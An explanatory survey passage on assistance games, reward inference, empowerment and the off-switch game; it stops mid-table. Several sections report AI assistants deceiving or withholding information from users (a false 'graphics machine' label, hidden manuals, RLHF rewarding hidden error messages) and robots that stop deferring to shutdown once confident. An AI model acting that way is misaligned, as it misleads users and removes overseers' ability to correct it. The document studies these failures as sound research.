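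Milli and Dragan conclude that the literal robot is more robust, but their proof only weakly supports this. The two mismatched pairs contain different humans, and the literal robot does better mainly because it has the better teacher. A designer, however, can choose only the robot. In the cooking game, choosing the literal robot loses 21.7 percentage points if the human teaches, while choosing the pragmatic robot loses 7.5 points if she doesn't. On these figures, the pragmatic robot would do better on average if more than about 26% of people taught.

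The proof also assumes that the teacher adapts to a literal robot. Someone who has settled on a private code with a pragmatic robot might completely confuse a literal one. For example, a person in the paperclips-and-staples game who made paperclips to ask for staples would confuse a literal robot.

### What happened with real demonstrations

Milli and Dragan's experiment is a more serious challenge to the pragmatic robot. They gave a literal and a pragmatic robot the recordings of people crossing coloured tiles from the 2016 experiment, which had 60 participants. The robots used the 2018 study's models of doing and showing, with settings that Ho and colleagues had chosen to resemble real demonstrations. Each robot had to guess which of the eight reward functions the person had.

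As the proof predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pragmatic robot with people who were trying to teach. The expected advantage of pragmatic interpretation was therefore absent under conditions that should have suited it, although the difference was not significant and so doesn't show that literal interpretation is better for teachers. The pragmatic robot did better when a program generated the lessons from the teaching model, so the advantage must have been absent with people because real teachers differ from the model.

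One likely difference is that some people in the showing group weren't teaching. The non-teaching model better described 89.7% of the people in the doing group, but the teaching model better described only 70.0% of those in the showing group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which 70% of people taught, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

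They also tried a model in which each person mixes the two kinds of behaviour from step to step. An even mixture fit the showing group best overall, but individuals varied widely. When the simulation included this variation, the pragmatic robot's accuracy again fell to 90%.

These drops are too small to explain the result, since a pragmatic robot with 90% accuracy would still have beaten the literal one. Real teachers must have differed from the model in other ways that hurt the pragmatic robot more. Milli and Dragan consider this the best reason to prefer a literal robot, because designers can't prepare for differences they don't know about. The evidence comes from one task and one model of teaching, and a better model might have given a different result.

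### Better predictions, worse inferences

Giving the pragmatic robot a more accurate human model did not improve its guesses when Milli and Dragan tried it. They used the mixture model, which predicted the showing group's moves far better than either simple model did. They point out that a model can predict people's actions better and still be worse at inferring what they want.

Their proof uses a small numerical example, which is easier to follow with invented labels. Harriet wants tea on three of nine mornings and coffee on the other six. The robot sees the first thing she touches.

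| | Tea tin | Kettle | Coffee jar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mornings when she wants tea | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Mornings when she wants coffee | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Model A: probability if she wants coffee | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Model B: probability if she wants coffee | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Both models give the correct proportions for tea, which are 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Model A also matches her behaviour exactly when she wants coffee, and it makes the nine observations four times as probable as Model B does. But now suppose the robot has to infer what she wants, starting each morning with even odds. The tin and the jar give her away under both models, so only the three kettle mornings matter. Model A leaves the odds even, and the probabilities it gives to the right drink on those mornings multiply to 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 0.125. Model B gives coffee a probability of 2/3, and since she wanted coffee on two of the three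 mornings, the product is 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3, or about 0.148. (The paper misprints this last figure, but its conclusion is correct.)

Model B wins here because two errors cancel out. The robot starts with even odds, although Harriet wants coffee twice as often as tea. Model B exaggerates the link between the kettle and coffee, which makes up for this. With the correct starting odds, Model A would score 0.148 and Model B only 0.128. So the example doesn't show that accuracy is harmful when everything else is right.

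In practice, though, every human model contains errors, and a model that predicts behavior better may not be better for inferring what a person wants. A model could predict Harriet's behavior better by learning that she always pauses at the door, but this doesn't help a robot infer which drink she wants if she pauses before both tea and coffee. Learning the human model from recordings, as the designers of AssistanceZero did, therefore doesn't guarantee good inferences. Designers could instead fit the model directly for accurate inference, but Milli and Dragan note that the calculation is much harder.

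One option is to make robots easier to teach instead of designing them to assume that people are teaching. People might teach a simple robot with predictable reactions better than a sophisticated one they don't understand.

### A belief that can't rise far enough

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, defend the pragmatic robot by showing that a literal robot can leave a person with no way to get what she wants. In their example, a human and a robot are building one of two shapes out of blocks. They have already stacked two blocks. The human will place one more, and then the robot will place the last. The wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

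Let b be the robot's starting probability that she wants the wide shape, and suppose she places her block at the side. A literal robot assumes that someone who wants the wide shape would always do this, while someone who wants the tall shape would do it half the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the wide shape becomes

b ÷ (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b/(1 + b)

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this the inference ceiling. It already assumes a perfectly rational human, so she can't raise the robot's belief further by choosing more carefully. If b is 1/4, the probability stops at 0.4, so the robot still thinks the tall shape is more likely and completes it by putting its own block on top. If she starts on top instead, the robot becomes certain that she wants the tall shape and places its block at the side. Whenever b is below 1/3, she gets the tall shape whatever she does.

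A pragmatic robot considers how the person would choose if she expected a literal robot that sometimes makes mistakes. Each correct block is worth 1 and each wrong block −1. The values below are calculated from the paper's formulas, with b = 1/4 and a noise setting of β = 1 for the imagined robot.

| Her first block | Value if she wants the wide shape | Value if she wants the tall shape |
|---|---|---|
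| At the side | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| On top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

If she wants the tall shape, she does better to start on top, because this leaves the robot in less doubt. So if she starts at the side, she must want the wide shape. The pragmatic robot becomes certain of this and places the second block at the side too, even if it initially gave the wide shape a very low probability.

This depends on imagining a literal robot that sometimes fails to act on its best guess. If it always acted on its best guess, both openings would lead to the tall shape, and neither would be a better signal.

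### What the theorem requires

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this single round of reasoning gives the best possible pair of policies in games that meet two conditions. First, no opening action can be optimal for a teaching human under more than one goal. Second, the human must be able to signal the goal while the pair still gets as much reward as if the robot had known it from the start. Even then, the result holds exactly only in the limit where both players are perfectly rational.

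The block game meets the first two conditions, but many tasks don't. In the paperclips-and-staples game, the human gives up some reward when she makes one of each as a signal to teach the robot. If a task has more goals than actions, some goals have to share a signal.

The third condition matters a lot with real people. With b = 1/4 and the values in the table, a noisily rational human with β = 5 would raise the pragmatic robot's belief in the wide shape to about 0.86. With β = 1, the belief would reach only about 0.40, no higher than the literal robot's maximum, and the robot would still build the wrong shape.

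Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply to Milli and Dragan that a pragmatic robot responds more to what people do, and so gives them more control, even if its human model is inaccurate. The block game lets us check this. Suppose a quarter of people want the wide shape, as the robot believes, and everyone acts without mistakes. The calculated success rates are:

| | Pragmatic robot | Literal robot |
|---|---|---|
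| Human teaches | 100% | 75% |
| Human does not teach | 62.5% | 75% |

Milli and Dragan's ranking also holds here. The pragmatic robot fails when someone who isn't teaching wants the tall shape and happens to start at the side. It does better on average only if more than a third of people teach.

But the literal robot's 75% is everyone who wants the tall shape and nobody who wants the wide one. Someone who wants the wide shape can't get it from the literal robot with either opening, whereas someone who gets the wrong shape from the pragmatic robot can avoid this next time by starting on top. So the pragmatic robot gives people more control if they discover how to use it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested their method only by calculation, so they don't know how many people would.

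### How two players come to share a code

Teaching works only if the human and the robot agree on what her actions mean. In the paperclips-and-staples game, the reversed code earned slightly less than the natural one, but Fisac and colleagues describe a case in which both codes work equally well. A human presses a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object, and either button can stand for either colour, so the players can't work out which code to use from mathematics alone.

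People often solve such problems by choosing the option that stands out, which economists call a focal point. Someone who has to meet a friend without having agreed on a time might choose noon. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac build a focal point into their method by starting from a human who isn't teaching. In the block game, placing a block at the side comes to mean "wide" because it was already a slightly better sign of the wide shape. People have some chance of guessing a code that develops from ordinary behaviour.

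Starting from ordinary behaviour doesn't guarantee that every goal gets a distinct signal, though. *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* (2019) points out that if each goal is matched with the action most informative about it, two goals can end up with the same action. The robot then can't tell the two goals apart, even if a different assignment would have given each its own action.

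Players who meet repeatedly can also learn a code from experience. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study a game of T rounds in which the human's preference may change from round to round. In each round she acts, the assistant sees her action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. The assistant never sees the preference, but it sees the reward, which the 2016 game doesn't allow. It can therefore learn by trial and error which responses to each of her actions work well.

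In this solution, the human does most of the planning. She uses her past preferences to calculate a good code and a good response to each signal, then follows her half of the plan. She changes the plan as rarely as possible to give the assistant time to adapt. The assistant doesn't need to know how the game works. It keeps a separate record for each human action and learns which response to that action has recently brought the most reward.

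Ananthakrishnan and colleagues compare the players' total reward over T rounds with that of the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight. They prove that it falls short of 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of that optimum by at most an amount that grows roughly as T^(3/4), so the shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. If the players agree beforehand on how a sequence of human actions encodes a new policy for the assistant, the bound grows only as √T. After 10,000 rounds, the two bounds are 0.1 and 0.01 per round, ignoring factors that depend on the number of actions. Nobody knows whether players can achieve the √T rate without such an agreement.

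### Why 63 per cent

The limit of 63% comes from the difficulty of finding a good code. Suppose Harriet has three gestures, and the robot can cook twenty dishes, each of which suits some of her moods. The gestures matter only as signals. The best code assigns one gesture to each of the three dishes that together suit the most moods. Finding those dishes is an example of the maximum coverage problem. In 1998, Uriel Feige proved that guaranteeing more than 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best coverage is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for doing so would also solve many problems that researchers believe have no fast solution.

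A simple method does reach this share. It starts with the dish that suits the most moods, then repeatedly adds the dish that covers the most new moods. If the best menu has k dishes, each choice closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap between the current coverage and the best menu's coverage. After k choices, at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the original gap is left. For three dishes, this is about 0.30, which guarantees 70% of the best coverage. As k grows, the fraction left approaches 1/e, or about 0.37, so the guarantee falls toward 63%.

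Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use Feige's result to prove that no efficient learning method for assistance games can guarantee a larger share, unless fast randomised programs can solve all those hard problems. The obstacle is computation, so it would remain even if one planner controlled both players. This limit applies to the worst case, and small games can still be easy to solve. With three gestures and twenty dishes, a computer can check all 1,140 possible menus.

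A more practical weakness of the guarantee is that the human has to follow the algorithm too, and few people would recalculate a code from a record of all their past preferences. The proof also assumes that the preferences don't depend on how the game has gone. If an opponent could choose each preference after studying the players' past behaviour, then in some games no learning method could stop the players from losing a fixed amount per round. Still, the division of labour seems realistic. A person who keeps her signals steady and a robot that adapts to them might develop a useful code without the mathematics.

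### An experiment that could settle the dispute

No existing study shows which robot people would do better with in ordinary use. In the experiments by Ho and colleagues, people made demonstrations for another person and never saw what the learner did with them. Milli and Dragan reused these demonstrations, so nobody could correct a robot that had misunderstood. In the pilot by Malik and colleagues, people did work with the robots, but there were only 12 participants, and they knew how each robot learned.

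A better experiment would randomly assign a few hundred people to a literal or a pragmatic robot, without telling them which they had. Each person would play perhaps thirty rounds of a cooking or building task and earn money according to the shared reward. Extra steps should reduce the reward, so that people teach only when they think it is worthwhile. In some rounds, the person should have a goal to which the robot assigns a low probability, because the literal robot's ceiling would matter there.

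A third group could work with a robot that starts out unsure whether the person is teaching and learns this along with what the person wants. Ho and colleagues describe such an observer in their 2020 paper. Milli and Dragan found no benefit from estimating how much each person teaches, but their robots had only recordings to learn from. A robot that works with the same person for thirty rounds would have much more evidence.

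The main measure should be how much reward people earn in each round, rather than how accurately the robot guesses their goals. If Milli and Dragan are right, the literal robot should do at least as well as the pragmatic one throughout, because people will keep departing from the teaching model in ways its designers didn't foresee. If Lazarski and Fernández Fisac are right, the pragmatic robot may start badly but should overtake the literal one as people learn how it interprets their actions. Its gains should be largest in the rounds where its first guess is wrong.

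## What the game still assumes about the human

Literal and pragmatic robots interpret Harriet's actions differently, but both assume that she has a reward function and knows what it is. The 2016 game changed some parts of inverse reinforcement learning but kept this assumption.

| | Spectator IRL | Assistance game |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's objective | The inferred reward, as its own | The human's reward, whatever it turns out to be |
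| Human's policy | Acts as if alone | Considers what the robot will learn |
| Who acts during learning | The human | Both |
| What counts as success | Finding the reward, or matching her performance | Her total reward, including while the robot learns |
| Form of the reward | One fixed scale for everything | Same |
| Who knows the reward | The human | Same |
| Possible rewards | A set the designer supplies | Same |
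| Prior over rewards | The robot has one | The human knows it too |
| Link from reward to behaviour | A human model | Same |

The first four rows list where the game differs from IRL. The other five list where it follows IRL, though its assumption about the prior is stronger. Researchers still rely on these assumptions. For example, in their 2026 paper, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac let only the human observe θ and give both players the same prior, as the earlier literature does.

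### The list of rewards and the shared prior

A robot can't learn a reward that its designer didn't include among the possibilities. The observer in the pan example considers only "tidy" and "easy-going". Suppose the woman hates mess but leaves her pans to soak because scrubbing would wake the baby. After three evenings of soaking, Bayes' rule puts the probability of "easy-going" above 99%, and every further evening makes the observer more confident of the wrong answer. She could tell a robot about the baby, but it could not use the explanation if none of its possible rewards involved noise.

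The shared prior matters when a person works out what the robot will learn from her actions. In the block game, she might think the literal robot starts with a probability of 1/2 for the wide shape. She then expects a block at the side to raise that probability to 2/3, so she expects to get the wide shape. If the robot actually starts at 1/4, it builds the tall one. Few people know what probabilities a machine starts with, so mistakes like this seem likely.

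### Preferences and biases

Harriet sets her alarm for seven and snoozes it until eight every morning. She may value the extra sleep more than a slow breakfast, or she may want to get up but lack the willpower. A helpful robot should let her sleep in the first case and open the curtains in the second. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argued in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of behaviour can settle such questions by itself.

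They divide a person into a reward function R and a planner p, which is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of her rationality and all of her biases. An observer sees only the policy that results, p(R). A two-line example shows the problem:

| Her reward | Her planner | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee 1, tea 0 | Picks the best option | Makes coffee |
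| Coffee 0, tea 1 | Picks the worst option | Makes coffee |

Reversing both the reward and the planner always leaves the behaviour unchanged. Harriet may also care about nothing and make coffee out of habit. For any reward and any policy, some planner produces that policy from that reward. Without assumptions about the planner, behaviour therefore cannot rule out any reward.

Watching the person in new circumstances, which helped in the pan example, doesn't help here because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows her whole policy, meaning what she would do in every situation. They also apply an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the robot does, there is a reward it can't rule out under which it loses at least half as much as the worst policy could ever lose.

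Preferring the simplest explanation does not reliably lead the observer to the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description. Changing "wants coffee and picks the best" into "wants tea and picks the worst" takes two minus signs, so the two programs are about equally long. The habit explanation is close to the shortest possible, because it contains little more than the policy, which every explanation has to reproduce.

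The explanation that most people would find reasonable needs more information, such as how strongly each bias affects the person. Psychologists have found that the last digits of people's social security numbers can influence what they will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner has to include many such details. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally that the reasonable explanation is more complex and call this a conjecture, but their result about the minus signs doesn't depend on it.

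### Why playing a game doesn't help

In a game, the robot has more behaviour to explain, because Harriet also answers questions, corrects mistakes and points at cupboards. The argument still applies, because these are actions too, and it covers her whole policy, including how she would respond to anything the robot might do. If she wanted tea but always picked the worst option, she would ask for coffee. The game excludes this possibility only by assuming that she plays well for her own reward.

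Interaction can remove the kind of ambiguity in the pan example. Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, studied a game in which the robot announces its policy and the human then chooses hers. By changing its policy, the robot changes the circumstances in which she acts. They proved that if she always responds optimally and the robot can create any circumstances, the robot has a policy that makes her response reveal her reward, except for its scale and zero point, which don't affect her choices.

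In the pan example, suppose the robot promises that if the woman leaves the pan to soak, there is a probability q that it will clean the pan at once. That would spare her both the night's mess and the morning's rinse. The expected penalty for soaking is then (1 − q)(m + 0.9e), and the penalty for scrubbing is still 2e. If she switches from scrubbing to soaking at q = 0.49, then m is about three times e. If she still scrubs at q = 0.99, then m is at least 199 times e. But someone who enjoyed mess and effort and always picked the option they liked least would switch at the same value of q.

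Kleine Büning and colleagues tested the idea with two programs moving a cart through a maze of 49 squares. One knew where three prizes were, and the other, the helper, could unlock two doors at a time. After a few rounds, a helper that kept trying new door policies lost much less reward than a helper that learned only from its partner's response to the first policy.

Something other than behaviour has to rule out the absurd explanations. People judge each other's wishes and weaknesses all the time and often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that they must share "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. One such assumption is that the human is noisily rational. In practice, the argument matters most for cases like the alarm clock, where both explanations are ordinary, because no designer would worry much about a Harriet who always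 does the opposite of what she wants.

Designers can't simply copy human judgement in those cases either, because people disagree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky in which people disagreed about which choice in a gambling puzzle was rational. Some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

### People who are still finding out what they want

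In the 2016 game, the human knows θ from the start. But someone arranging a new desk may have to try several layouts before she knows which she likes. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies how a robot could help a person who is still learning her own preferences.

They adapted a standard problem in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown chances of paying out and must find the best one by playing. In each round, the human asks for a machine. The robot plays that machine or a different one, and the human sees whether it pays. The robot tries to get her as many payments as possible, but it never sees them.

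If she already knew the best machine and only occasionally slipped, the robot could play the one she had asked for most often. That strategy can fail badly with someone who is still learning. Suppose she tries the best machine once, has bad luck, and moves to a mediocre one. The robot takes her requests as a sign that she prefers the mediocre machine and keeps playing it, so she never sees anything that would change her mind. Chan and colleagues proved that the pair can remain stuck forever.

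A robot that accounts for the person's learning can occasionally play the machines she neglects, so that she sees how they perform. With this help, the pair ends up playing the best machine almost every time, as long as she most often asks for the one with the best record so far.

Chan and colleagues then trained neural networks to help five simulated learners in games with four machines and 50 rounds. The table shows how many payments the robot added or lost compared with no help.

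| How the simulated human learns | Robot knows how she learns | Robot assumes she already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the best record so far, sometimes picks at random | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats after a payment, switches after a miss | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each machine in proportion to its chance of being best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours promising machines she has tried little | +2.43 | +1.28 |
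| Learns almost optimally | −0.71 | −1.50 |

The robot that ignored the human's learning did more harm than good for four of the five learners. The near-optimal learner had little to gain from any robot. It did slightly worse with a robot that modeled it correctly, which Chan and colleagues attribute to imperfect training.

The exception in the fourth row matters because Chan and colleagues describe that strategy as a model of human behaviour. The experiment, which had no human participants, therefore shows that a robot that ignores learning can be worse than no help, but not that it usually would be with real people. Even a robot that accounts for her learning doesn't always help. The learner in the first row benefited only when the robot had exactly the right model of how she learned, and lost payments with every other model.

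The learner in the second row gained the most. On her own she plays badly, because she leaves even the best machine after a single miss. But the robot can infer from each request whether her last play paid, so it can do the planning for her. With its help she fell 3.5 payments short of always playing the best machine, while the near-optimal learner fell 3.2 short alone. A person whose actions are easy to interpret can therefore do nearly as well with help as a much better learner does alone.

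In another version, the robot could either play a machine itself or let the human choose. It learned to play machines at random first so that she could see the results, then watch what she chose, and finally take over and play the machine she seemed to favour. A robot trained with a human who already knew the best machine skipped the random play.

The reward probabilities stay fixed throughout, so the human discovers preferences they had from the start. The model can't represent someone who comes to like coffee because the robot keeps serving it.

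### Options that a person can't rank

A single reward function also ranks every pair of options, but people sometimes can't rank two options. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) considers a person who has several utility functions and no settled way of trading them off. If forced to choose, she weighs them on the spot, and the weights vary from one occasion to the next.

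Suppose Harriet is looking for a flat and cares about quiet and convenience. The scores below are invented.

| Flat | Quiet | Convenience |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 9 |
| C | 7 | 2 |

Let w be the weight she gives to quiet and 1 − w the weight she gives to convenience, and suppose w is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75. Flat A scores 3 + 5w and flat B scores 9 − 5w, so she prefers B whenever w is below 0.6, which has a probability of 70%. She always prefers A to C, because A is quieter and more convenient.

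A robot that assumes one noisy reward function will count the 30% of choices in favour of A as mistakes. At the average weight, flats A, B and C score 5.5, 6.5 and 4.5, so B beats A by 1 and A beats C by 1. Because these differences are equal, the noisily rational model predicts that Harriet will choose equally reliably between both pairs. But she wavers between A and B and is consistent about A and C, so no single value of β fits both.

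Benavoli and colleagues prove a general version of this. A perfectly rational person who has to choose between options she can't compare appears to make errors, and the errors seem largest where her values conflict. They point out that developers usually collect data for training language models this way, by asking people to pick the better of two answers without letting them say they can't compare the two.

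They propose letting people say so and having the robot learn several utility functions at once. The robot then treats one option as better only if it scores higher on all of them, or uses a similar rule. This describes Harriet more accurately but gives the robot less guidance. The robot can reject flat C, but it has no basis for choosing between A and B, so it must leave that decision to her. It also has more to learn, so it will be uncertain more often.

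Benavoli and colleagues support this account with theory; they assume a particular way of resolving conflicts and didn't test it on people. Harriet's wavering could have other causes, such as a noisy week at home that makes her care more about quiet. "Non-Archimedean" in the title refers to priorities that no amount of a lesser good can outweigh. They use such priorities mainly to make a machine obey a shutdown command.

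### When each player sees only part of the world

In the 2016 game, both players see the whole state of the world, and θ is the only hidden information. Real assistants often see things their users don't. For example, a chatbot that searches the web reads the pages and shows the user only a summary. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) therefore gives each player separate observations. This brings back the full difficulty that the 2016 reduction to a single planner avoided.

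They asked whether an assistant that shares the human's reward would ever hide information from her. In one example, a user asks for a list of available versions of a software package, and only the assistant knows which of them work with the rest of her system. Suppose two of the five versions work. If she picks one at random from the full list, she succeeds 40% of the time. If the assistant can't send messages but can remove versions from the list, the best policy is to remove the three that don't work.

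This kind of interference is fairly harmless, because a user who knows the assistant's policy learns more from the short list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues also proved that the assistant never needs to hide anything if it has no private information, or if it can freely tell the user what it knows and she understands it.

In a more troubling example, a user has to choose between two computers for a job. She cares a lot about whether a computer is built for graphics processing, and only slightly about the brand of its main processor. Neither computer is built for graphics, so her choice would reveal only her brand preference. The assistant falsely labels one of them as a graphics machine and uses her choice to schedule a later job for her. It would not need to deceive her to serve her better if she could state her preferences instantly and reliably, but Emmons and colleagues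 expect that communication will often take time and sometimes fail.

The noisily rational human model creates an incentive of its own. Suppose a user has to choose between two settings for a command. The worse setting is worth 0 and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A long manual tells her which is better and by how much, while a short summary tells her only which is better. With β = 1, the formula gives these results:

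| What she reads | Probability of choosing correctly | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Manual, difference of 1 | 0.731 | 0.73 |
| Manual, difference of 7 | 0.999 | 6.99 |
| Manual, overall | 0.865 | 3.86 |
| Summary | 0.982 | 3.93 |

The summary leads to the better outcome, so the best assistant withholds the manual. The formula gives this result because it assumes that people make more mistakes when they know that little is at stake. Emmons and colleagues instead explain that the manual is more complicated and easier to misread, but the formula doesn't include a document's length or difficulty. People may sometimes behave as the formula assumes, but here an assumption inherited from IRL is enough to make an assistant hide information.

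Emmons and colleagues also simulated a user choosing among five products, some of which the assistant could hide. When the user chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five, in effect choosing for the user. With more rational users, it did better by hiding fewer, because hiding a product also destroyed information that only the user had.

### Relaxing one assumption at a time

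Supporters of assistance games can cite these studies to defend them. The game has few parts, so researchers can see what it assumes and change one part at a time. In each study, the change let them work out what a good assistant should do differently.

This kind of model can also expose problems in other methods. Emmons and colleagues describe an assistant that installs software on a remote computer. The installation works half the time, and running an experiment afterwards is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it didn't. A user who can't see the outcome should not run the experiment, since it is worth −0.5 on average. If the assistant turns on error messages, she can run it only when the installation has worked, which is worth 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore turns them on. Earlier work had shown that reinforcement learning from human feedback can reward a system for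 hiding error messages, because people give better ratings when they don't see errors.

The defence is sound but limited. Each study changed only one or two assumptions, while real people have mixed preferences, are still learning what they prefer, and see only part of the world, all at the same time. The changes also make the game harder to solve. And researchers have to notice an assumption before they can relax it, which is difficult when the assumption is that the list of possible rewards is complete.

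The argument about biases is different, because a designer can replace one human model with another but can't do without one.

### Helping without inferring a reward

An assistant could avoid these problems by not inferring what the person wants. The method in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* instead increases her empowerment, measured as the mutual information between her present action and a later state. Mutual information is how much an observer can learn about one from knowing the other.

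Suppose Harriet is in a corridor and turns left or right with equal probability. If the two doors lead to different rooms, an observer who sees her turn knows which room she will end up in, and the mutual information between her turn and her final room is one bit. If a box blocks the right-hand door and she ends up in the left-hand room either way, the mutual information is zero. A robot that maximises her empowerment will move the box without knowing what she wants from either room.

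In practice, a neural network learns to predict later states from the current state, with and without knowing the human's action. The robot earns more reward when knowing the action improves the prediction. The robot also counts future empowerment, so it has a reason to prepare for choices the human will face later.

Myers and colleagues tested the method in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, where its partner was a program that imitated human players. The table shows the average reward.

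| Kitchen | New empowerment method | Earlier empowerment method | Reward inference | Random robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 36.7 | 60.3 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 5.7 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 5.1 | 39.2 | 69.3 |

The new empowerment method did best in all three kitchens. But the robot that inferred rewards did about as well as a random one in two of them and much worse than random in the third. The results show that empowerment beats reward inference when the inference fails, but they are little evidence of how it would compare with an assistant that inferred rewards well.

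Myers and colleagues also proved that the square root of empowerment is at most β/e times the human's average reward, where e ≈ 2.718. Increasing empowerment therefore raises the guaranteed minimum for that reward. The method itself needs neither a human model nor a prior over rewards, but the proof assumes that the human is noisily rational and that her possible rewards are spread evenly over all states. It also assumes that she can reach every state and that the robot looks far enough ahead.

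The guarantee also holds on average over many possible rewards, but a particular person may want something that reduces her options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who decide to have a child and then have far fewer choices about where to go on holiday. An assistant that maximised their options might discourage them from having the child. The idea that more influence is better is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. It is reasonable for someone who faces obstacles, but less so for someone ready to commit to a decision.

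The designer also has to decide whom to empower. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) considers a bystander who shares the space with the user. Without an assistant, the bystander's actions lead to many different outcomes, but once an assistant has learned to empower the user, those actions may all lead to the same outcome.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to language models that help people write programs. The assistant learns to write only predictable text, so that the programmer can concentrate on design decisions. The method creates training examples by using a language model to estimate the probability of each possible continuation, then keeping the longest one whose probability stays above a threshold. For example, if the next five words have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.4, the continuation's probability is their product, which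 is 0.83 after four words and 0.33 after five. With a threshold of 0.5, the assistant would write four words and leave the fifth to the programmer.

This is a sensible way to divide the work, and nobody has to define what the programmer wants. But the assistant relies on predicting what she would write, so if programmers often make the same error at a certain point, it may learn to make that error for them.

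## Whether a robot that serves an unknown reward stays open to correction

If any of these inherited assumptions is wrong, a robot may try to do something Harriet doesn't want, and she will need to stop it. A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to prevent that because, as Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. Supporters of assistance games hoped that a robot serving an unknown reward would be corrigible without a special rule. Critics replied that the robot would stay corrigible only until it thought it knew the reward.

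### The off-switch game

Suppose Harriet's robot is about to throw out a box of old papers. Let U be the value to her of throwing them out, compared with doing nothing. The robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to her wanting the space, which would make U +10, and 0.4 to her missing the papers, which would make U −10.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a robot three options in this kind of situation. It can act without giving her a chance to stop it. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

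Acting is worth the average of U, written E[U], which is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2. If the robot waits, a rational Harriet allows the action when U is positive and switches the robot off when U is negative. Waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)], which is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0, or 6. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, waiting is never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. Here waiting is worth 4 more than acting, which is the expected loss that Harriet prevents, 0.4 × 10.

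The robot waits because it can learn about U from Harriet's decision. If the switch went off at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 1, and the robot would do better to act. So her choice has to depend on what she wants, but she doesn't have to think about what the robot believes. The result therefore also holds if the designer treats her as part of the environment, as long as the model links her behaviour to her reward.

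The advantage of waiting shrinks as the robot becomes more confident:

| Probability that U is +10 | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Advantage of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

If the robot is certain of the reward, acting and waiting for Harriet are equally good as long as she makes no mistakes, but the slightest chance that she will stop it by mistake makes acting better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that such a robot will wait only for a perfectly rational human.

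### People who press the switch by mistake

Suppose Harriet makes the right decision with probability q, whatever U is, and the robot assigns probability p ≥ 1/2 to U = +10. Waiting is then worth 10(p + q − 1) and acting is worth 10(2p − 1), so the robot waits only if q is greater than p. For example, a robot that is 99% sure that U = +10 will act without waiting for a person who is right 95% of the time.

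Sometimes it should. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, and say that it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. They also derived the advantage of waiting when the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

advantage = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(correction)

π′ measures how sharply the probability that the human allows the action rises with U, and a correction means that she overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if corrections came at random, and the first is what it gains because they don't. This gain grows with the robot's uncertainty. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) solved the game for any belief and any pattern of human error in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, and found that the robot's choice depends on only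 five statistics.

A designer can't solve this by making the robot permanently unsure about the reward. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

### When the robot has information of its own

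In the original game, Harriet knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. In their example, an assistant has some code for deleting a user's files. The user knows whether her computer runs the old or new version of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

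| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
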